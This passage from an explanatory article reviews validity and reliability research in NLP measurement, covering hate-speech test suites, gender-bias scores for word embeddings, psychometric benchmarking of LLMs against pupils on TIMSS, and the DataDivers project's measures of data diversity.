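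*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the tests to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of results, Gemini recognised 93% of the implicitly hateful sentences, OpenAI's o3 79% and a DeepSeek model 29%. Their scores were closer on direct threats, at 99%, 88% and 77%.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four current LLMs, including GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, on all 3,728 original HateCheck cases. Each model had to give a label, a confidence score and a reason for every case, so that its reasons could be compared when the group in a sentence changed. The paper's subtitle describes the result as "measurement non-invariance", which means that the same instrument measures different things for different groups. A model could have this problem even if all its labels were correct, in which case HateCheck's accuracy scores would not reveal it.

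### Consistent scores for gender bias

HateCheck has cases with agreed labels, but nobody knows the true gender bias of a word embedding. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, therefore examined whether the usual scores are at least consistent. To get a score for "poetry", a researcher chooses a pair of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", and applies a scoring rule. One of the most common rules is

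bias(poetry) = cos(poetry, father) − cos(poetry, mother)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A positive score means that "poetry" is closer to "father". Researchers usually average the scores over several gender pairs, and over several words if they want a score for a topic such as the arts. A second rule, RIPA, also uses the embeddings directly but adjusts for their length in a different way. A third, NBM, counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender.

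Du, Fang and Nguyen used three text collections and two algorithms. For each combination they trained 32 sets of embeddings that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They then tested three kinds of reliability.

Test-retest reliability, the consistency of a score across random seeds, was acceptable for most words and gender pairs, with values above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rare words were less reliable, but even in the full vocabulary of one collection, only about 0.1% of words had a reliability below 0.5.

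To measure inter-rater consistency, Du and colleagues treated the three scoring rules as three people rating the same words. Agreement was low for most words, whichever texts the researchers used, even though the rules' scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with each other. This is possible because the agreement measure is stricter than a correlation and falls if two rules spread their scores over different ranges. The researchers also calculated it separately for each word, across the gender pairs. The rules may therefore rank words similarly but disagree about how biased a particular word is. A researcher testing whether a method has removed the bias could get a different answer by switching rules.

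Internal consistency is the agreement among the parts of one score, for example among the eight words that represent mathematics. It was acceptable for most topics and for the gender pairs, but it depended on the texts. For the mathematics words, it was good in embeddings from a Reddit forum about science but often poor in those from a forum about history.

A score could be highly reliable on all three and still not be valid. A rule that measured gender bias by counting the letters in a word would give the same result every time, but the result would have nothing to do with gender. Du and colleagues left validity to later research, but they cited a study which found that bias in embeddings does not always match bias in the programs that use them. If a score is meant to predict unfair treatment by such programs, this mismatch is a more serious problem than slight changes in the score from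 one random seed to another.

### Testing validity without a correct answer

In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) showed how to collect evidence of validity for embeddings. They treated people's understanding of a survey question as the construct and the question's embedding as an attempt to measure it. They wrote 5,436 questions by combining topics with different phrasings, and examined four kinds of validity.

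An embedding has content validity if it covers everything relevant about a question. To test this, the researchers trained a simple program to predict a question's properties from its embedding, and compared the results with those from random numbers. With the best embeddings, the program matched questions on similar topics 93% of the time, compared with at most 55% for random numbers. But no embedding did better than random numbers at identifying the general type of question, such as whether it was about a feeling or an expectation.

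Convergent validity means that measures of similar things agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different things do not. For example, the embedding of "How good is the state of health services in your country?" should be closer to that of the same question about medical services than to that of one about religious services. Three models designed for whole sentences got 95% to 98% of such comparisons right, while the older word embeddings and the original BERT did not do so consistently. In a second version, a reworded question about health services had to be closer to the original than an identically worded one about religious services, and the three models were right 87% to 99% of the time. The researchers chose which topics counted as similar, so the results depend on their judgement.

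Predictive validity is whether a measure predicts what it should. Fang and colleagues used embeddings, together with background information such as education and income, to predict how 2,204 people in the UK had answered 94 questions in the European Social Survey. Each prediction was for a question that the program had not seen in training. The best correlation with the real answers was 0.41, compared with 0.19 when they predicted each person's average answer. But the same program reached 0.34 with random numbers in place of the embeddings, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the embeddings' meaning. The best result came from an original BERT model, which had done badly in the comparisons of health and religious services. Fang and colleagues suspect that cosine similarity is unsuitable for that model. Another possible explanation is that an embedding can be valid for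 one purpose and not for another.

Measures of reliability can also have validity problems. Researchers often fine-tune a model several times with different seeds and report how much its accuracy varies. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, point out that two models can both score 50% by being right about opposite halves of the test data, so their accuracy is perfectly stable although they disagree about every example. Du and Nguyen compared variation in accuracy with six other measures, based on individual predictions or the models' internal representations, and found that the measures tended to differ more when models were more stable. They recommend using several measures.

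### PATCH: putting models and pupils on one scale

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing LLMs, often come with claims about how well people would do on them. According to the paper that introduced GSM8K, a popular set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, object that GSM8K's developers had not tried the problems on a representative sample of pupils. They also note that GSM8K covers only algebra and does not specify a grade.

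Their alternative comes from psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and traits that nobody can observe directly. A researcher first defines the ability and the group of people for comparison, then finds or develops a test that has already worked well on a representative sample of that group. The model takes the same test, and item response theory converts all the answers into estimates of ability. For a multiple-choice question, the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

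P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers, and c is the chance that a very weak test taker guesses correctly. On a four-option question where c is 0.25 and a is 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 63% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% one unit higher on the ability scale and 37% one unit lower. For open-ended questions c is 0, and a variant of the formula allows partial credit. The values for each question come from pupils' answers, and a model's estimated ability is the θ that makes its pattern of answers most likely. This places pupils and models on the same scale.

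Fang, Oberski and Nguyen illustrate the advantage with an example in which answering two hard questions correctly implies more ability than answering one hard and one easy question correctly. The formula does not quite work this way when everyone answers the same questions. A correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination, regardless of difficulty, unless guessing is possible. In that case, a correct answer to a question far above someone's level counts for less, because it may have been luck. Difficulty also matters when test takers answer different questions, because a plain percentage would favour those given easier ones.

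They tested the method on 88 questions from TIMSS 2011, an international study of school mathematics and science. The eighth-grade mathematics test had representative samples from 56 countries and regions, typically about 4,000 pupils from 150 schools in each. Many of the questions include pictures, so they chose four models that could process images: GPT-4V, Gemini-Pro-Vision and two versions of Qwen-VL. They gave each model 11 slightly different versions of the instructions and marked the answers by hand using the official TIMSS rules.

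GPT-4V came first by either method, ahead of the average pupil in every region. Its lead over second-placed South Korea was statistically significant by percentage of correct answers but not by item response theory (p = 0.24), partly because item response theory usually gives wider margins of error for the pupils. Hungary fell five places, but most of the ranking changed little. Fang and colleagues had expected similar rankings because TIMSS had already removed bad questions, and they think the two methods would differ more on a benchmark of uneven quality.

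They conclude that the method rejects "super-human performance" by GPT-4V. That is too strong, because GPT-4V had the highest estimate, and a difference that is not significant may still be real. The comparison was also with the average 13- or 14-year-old in each region, a low standard for "super-human". All four models are now old, and the procedure is the more lasting contribution, especially the requirement that anyone comparing a model with people specify which people.

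Developing a validated test is expensive because it requires specialists and large samples, and most testing organisations keep their questions secret. Fang and colleagues knew of only two academic tests, TIMSS and the reading test PIRLS, that researchers could use without a formal agreement, and only from certain years. Public questions may also end up in a model's training data. The researchers thought this unlikely for their four models because none recognised the questions' identification codes, but that is weak evidence, since a model could have been trained on a question without its code. The test must also be hard enough that models get some questions wrong. The method gives no finite estimate of ability for a model that answers everything correctly, so an eighth-grade test cannot rank models that all get full marks.

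The common scale may also be unsuitable for LLMs, because its difficulty values come from pupils and only apply to a model if roughly the same questions are hard for it. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports that the correlations between LLMs' and people's responses to test questions were not very strong, though they were higher for reading comprehension than for other subjects. A model and a pupil with the same estimate may therefore be good at quite different things. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a test validated only on people may not be valid for LLMs, and they call for tests validated on both. Until those exist, they consider a test validated on people better than an unvalidated one.

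## Measuring the diversity of data

NLP researchers often call a dataset diverse, usually as praise. In her ERC project, DataDivers, Nguyen wants to replace this praise with measurements of diversity. As with the bias scores, this raises the question of whether the measurements are valid.

### The DataDivers project

The project, which runs until 2029, also aims to find out how diversity affects models and to use diversity in data collection and model training. Diversity always refers to a particular dimension, so a collection can be diverse in one respect and uniform in another. News articles, for example, may cover hundreds of topics in nearly the same formal language. In the project description on CORDIS, Nguyen calls sociolinguistic diversity crucial but overlooked.

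In her interview with Utrecht University, Nguyen said that a hate speech detector can learn to associate irrelevant names or topics with hate, and that more diverse training data might prevent such mistakes. She also expects such training to make models work better on texts unlike their training data, such as texts in dialect. To test this, she plans to train models on datasets with different levels of diversity and compare their accuracy, how well they work for different demographic groups and how quickly they learn new tasks. If some types of diversity matter, developers could give certain texts more weight in training or change how they collect data.

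### Claims of diversity

In *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) argue that researchers rarely explain what they mean by diverse data. The developers of one evaluation dataset wrote that it covered "a diverse range of text genres", but later critics found it "hardly diverse". Nobody can settle such a disagreement, or say how far results on that dataset apply elsewhere, without defining and measuring diversity.

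Even researchers who measure diversity may measure less than they claim. Some report "instruction diversity" when they have only measured how much the instructions differ in meaning. Many measures use distances between embeddings, which show how similar the texts are but not what the dataset is missing. Nguyen and Ploeger add that embedding quality may vary across dialects. If so, the scores could be least reliable for the texts that matter most to the project.

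They also want researchers to consider who wrote and labelled the data. If a dataset keeps only the majority label for each text, minority views disappear, however varied the annotators were. They recommend evaluating the measures with methods that Nguyen had already applied to embeddings of survey questions, such as checking whether a measure gives higher scores to datasets known to be more diverse.

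Nguyen and Ploeger acknowledge that any numerical measure of diversity loses nuance and that a diversity score could become a goal in itself. Someone who maximised the score blindly could fill a dataset with irrelevant texts.

Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, show that the field measures diversity inconsistently. They analysed 269 papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title, of which 188 measured diversity. These used about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and sometimes one name covered different calculations. Most endorsed diversity without justifying it, although it is not always desirable. A system that writes stories needs varied output, but one that answers factual questions should be precise.

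### Variety, balance and disparity

Estève and colleagues and the Utrecht researchers both use a framework by Andy Stirling, who divided diversity into three components. Variety is the number of categories, so a dataset with 30 texts each about football, tennis and rugby has a variety of three. Balance is how evenly the texts are spread over the categories, and it would be much lower if 80 of the 90 texts were about football. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other, and it would be higher if the topics were football, cooking and tax law.

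Distinguishing between variety, balance and disparity helps to determine whether a larger dataset is more diverse. For example, adding a thousand football texts to a dataset that already consists mostly of them would leave variety and disparity unchanged and make the balance worse.

The most common measure that uses embeddings is the mean pairwise distance:

mean pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ

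Here n is the number of texts, dᵢⱼ is the distance between texts i and j (usually 1 minus their cosine similarity), and the sum runs over all pairs. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, instead estimates the effective number of different texts. It starts from a table of the similarities between all texts, including each text's similarity of 1 to itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this table add up to 1 and describe how the collection is spread over independent directions. The score is

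Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two texts with a similarity of 0.5, the table has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a score of about 1.75. The score is 1 for two identical texts, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and 2 for two completely dissimilar texts, whose eigenvalues are both 0.5.

The Vendi Score responds much more strongly to added variety than the mean pairwise distance does. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 texts has 10 equally large topics, and that texts are identical within a topic and wholly dissimilar across topics. The mean pairwise distance is 0.90 and the Vendi Score is 10. With 50 topics, the Vendi Score rises to 50, but the mean pairwise distance rises only to 0.98, because most pairs already came from different topics. Real texts don't divide so cleanly, and other differences between them can easily obscure a change as small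 as 0.08.

### A benchmark for the measures

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), including Ploeger and Nguyen, examined measures of data diversity experimentally. They collected 21 measures and grouped them into four families by how they are calculated. Distance-based measures summarise the distances between texts, and geometry-based measures describe the shape or size of the cloud of embeddings. Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi Score, describe how the embeddings are distributed. Graph-based measures first connect the texts in a network.

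Their benchmark, EmbDivBench, consists of series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one component of diversity changes. For variety, the number of topics rises from 10 to 50. For balance, the datasets range from topics of equal size to one topic with half of all items. For disparity, there are always 50 topics, but they come from 10 to 50 broader domains. The researchers built every series five times from simulated points and five times from Wikipedia sentences, using the article's topic as the category. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct ordering. Swapping two neighbouring datasets lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

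In the simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation, but none did so on the Wikipedia sentences. There, Graph Entropy had the highest average over the three components (0.88), ahead of Cluster Inertia (0.85), Chamfer Distance (0.82) and the Vendi Score (0.77). Mean pairwise distance had an average correlation about half as high as in the simulation, and Su and colleagues advise against using this measure.

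They recommend different measures for different components:

- For variety, they suggest Chamfer Distance, the average distance from a text to its nearest neighbour, or MST Dispersion, the total length of the shortest network that connects all texts.
- For balance, they suggest Graph Entropy.
- For disparity, they suggest MST Dispersion, although Graph Entropy did better in the main experiment (0.80 against 0.68). Averaged over three embedding models, MST Dispersion was ahead, with 0.70 against 0.61.

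The advice against mean pairwise distance is also less certain than it sounds, because the results depended on the embedding model. The measure captured variety and balance poorly with MiniLM, the main model, but reasonably well with Qwen3. The researchers had used Qwen3 to select topics that were far apart, which may have made the task easier for that model.

Disparity was the hardest component to measure, which may be partly due to the benchmark. The benchmark is based on the assumption that topics from different domains are further apart, but Wikipedia puts "History of mathematics" under history and "Mathematician" under mathematics. One author checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their topic. This noise was similar across the datasets in a series, so it probably lowered the correlations without favouring a particular order.

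No measure responded to only one component, so a higher score doesn't show whether a dataset has more topics, a better balance or topics that differ more. This complicates the survey by Estève and colleagues, who used the measures' formulas to assign them to components. They classified both mean pairwise distance and Graph Entropy as measures of disparity, but the benchmark supports Graph Entropy most clearly as a measure of balance.

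The two findings are compatible because the papers define categories differently. If every text is its own category, the average distance between texts is disparity by definition, but if the categories are topics, the average also depends on the number and size of the topics. Only an experiment can show how well a measure works on real embeddings, but the survey is broader because it includes measures that do not use embeddings, such as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Estève and colleagues doubt that this ratio measures diversity at all, because it can fall when a text gains new words.

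### The emb-diversity tool

In July 2026, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues released a free program with 22 measures of diversity (*emb-diversity*, 2026). The user supplies texts and chooses an embedding model, which determines the kind of diversity measured. A semantic model is used for diversity of meaning and a style model for diversity of style. The program also accepts other data, such as recordings of speakers.

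To test the three default measures, the researchers drew 1,000 lines from news texts, then samples of the same size from mixtures with more and more kinds of text.

| Sources | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 6,898.4 | 0.812 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 137.6 | 6,897.5 | 0.917 |
| The same and GitHub | 178.8 | 6,900.9 | 0.941 |
| The same and YouTube | 202.7 | 6,902.2 | 0.952 |

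Graph Entropy, the overall winner of the benchmark, fell at the first step, while the measure that the Utrecht researchers advise against rose at every step. This test was easier than the benchmark because variety and probably disparity increased together, but it also shows that Graph Entropy is hard to interpret. For each text, Graph Entropy divides the distances to all other texts by their total, calculates the entropy (evenness) of the resulting shares, and then adds up the entropies for all texts. The maximum for 1,000 texts is about 6,906.8, and all four scores are within 0.2% of it.

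Dividing by the total also removes the overall size of the distances. Three texts that are all equally far apart get the same Graph Entropy whether the distance is 0.1 or 0.9. The measure can detect that some topics are closer together than others, as in the benchmark, but not that all texts have moved apart by the same factor. One of nine researchers who tried the program complained that the documentation had little guidance on whether a difference between scores was meaningful, and the team added a section on interpretation.

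A comparison of 826 essays by people with 826 by LLMs found similar diversity of meaning, with Vendi Scores of 89.0 for people and 83.8 for LLMs. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had matched the essays by topic. The essays by people were more diverse in style, with a Vendi Score of 3.3 against 1.57 and a mean pairwise distance of 0.348 against 0.089. This difference is harder to dismiss because two quite different measures show it.

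It still depends on one collection of essays and one style model, which Wegmann developed with Nguyen and another colleague. The benchmark's natural texts also tested only diversity of meaning. Nobody has yet shown in the same way that these measures correctly rank real datasets by their diversity of style or dialect, the kind Nguyen most wants to add to the field.

### What a model does with varied data

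Collecting varied texts may achieve little if a later training step hides the variation. One such step is tokenization, which splits text into the units that a model processes. A tokenizer may keep "doing" whole but split "doin" into "do" and "in". The model then has to learn what the pieces mean together, although the split could also help it detect the unusual ending.

For *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) trained a small BERT model with each of several tokenizers. The tokenizers differed in the texts used to build the vocabulary, the size of the vocabulary, and the pre-tokenizer, which is a set of rules for where a text must be split first. For example, a rule that separates letters from digits prevents "b4" from becoming one unit. They then compared the models on tasks where a model should ignore variation, such as judging whether two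 questions mean the same thing, and tasks where it should detect variation, such as judging whether two texts have the same author. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Vocabulary size | Tasks where a model should ignore variation | Tasks where a model should detect variation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75.6 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 | 76.0 | 61.9 |
| 32,000 | 76.6 | 63.2 |
| 64,000 | 76.3 | 63.6 |
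| 128,000 | 76.1 | 63.1 |

The best size was 32,000 for tasks that require ignoring variation and 64,000 for tasks that require detecting it. The differences between the two sizes are only 0.3 and 0.4 points, and the researchers trained one model per tokenizer, so chance could account for them. Correlations across all the tokenizers are better evidence that the two kinds of task call for different tokenizers. Models whose tokenizers split texts into more units tended to score lower on tasks that require ignoring variation (−0.45) and higher on tasks that require detecting it (0.37).

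Wegmann and colleagues conclude that the pre-tokenizer matters most, but that is largely because models without one did very badly. Among the four pre-tokenizers, average scores differed by at most 0.9 points on the first group and 2.0 on the second, less than the differences between vocabulary sizes. All the models had 110 million parameters, far fewer than current LLMs.

Developers can also lose variation when they select training data. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines methods for reducing a dataset to a small, useful part. These methods use a reference model to represent each example as numbers, then apply an algorithm that favours difficult, diverse or relevant examples. The researchers studied which step matters more.

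They compared three representations. Hidden states are a model's internal representations of a text, much like embeddings. The loss is the size of the model's error on an example. The gradient is the change in the model's parameters that would increase that error fastest, so training moves them the opposite way. For a simple classifier with two classes, the gradient is

g = −y h / (1 + e^z)

where h is the hidden state, y is the correct label (1 or −1), and z is large when the model is confidently right. The gradient of an easy example is therefore close to zero, and all easy examples look alike. Difficult examples keep their differences, and the label affects the result too. Hidden states on their own contain neither the label nor how difficult the example was for the model.

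When each method kept 30% of a dataset of online abuse, the choice of representation strongly affected which examples were selected. Two algorithms, one selecting for difficulty and the other for relevance, shared 79% of their selections when both used gradients. When the difficulty algorithm was run once with gradients and once with hidden states, its two selections overlapped by only 26%, slightly less than the 30% expected by chance.

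When Du and colleagues trained models on the selected examples, methods that used hidden states did no better than random selection. Methods that used gradients generally worked well, but no algorithm, including the one that favoured diversity, was always best. The more than 1,200 models they trained were all small and task-specific, so the results may not hold for the initial training of LLMs.

The result raises a concern for the whole project, because the measures in EmbDivBench use embeddings that mostly reflect meaning, and a model can learn the same thing from two texts with very different meanings.

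### From diversity to fairness

The DataDivers studies published so far mostly address the first aim, measuring diversity. They show that common measures disagree and that some follow known changes in a dataset better than others. Nguyen also plans to test whether more diverse training data makes models fairer, using datasets of different diversity and comparing results across demographic groups, but this experiment has not yet been published.

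The existing results are tentative and mixed. Wegmann and colleagues expected Twitter texts to contain more language varieties than Wikipedia. On tasks that involve detecting variation, a model with a vocabulary built from Twitter averaged 63.4, compared with 62.8 for one with a vocabulary built from Wikipedia. But on tasks rewritten in simulated dialects such as Indian English and African American English, the Twitter vocabulary scored 78.7 and the Wikipedia vocabulary 79.3. These differences are small, and they reflect only the choice of vocabulary, because both models then learned from the same texts.

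In the pruning study, a gradient-based method that selected for relevance kept very few hateful examples from a dataset in which 10% were hateful. Du and colleagues corrected this by making the method keep the original proportion of labels. A developer could keep the original proportion of dialects in the same way, if the dataset records them, without calculating a diversity score.

In the planned experiments, the effect of diversity could be hard to separate from the effect of adding relevant texts. Suppose developers add texts in a dialect, and a model improves for speakers of that dialect. The dataset has become more diverse, but it also contains more examples of what the model was bad at, and a count of those texts might predict the improvement just as well as a measure of diversity. To show that diversity itself helps, Nguyen would have to find gains that such counts cannot explain,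 for example on a dialect that is in none of the training sets.
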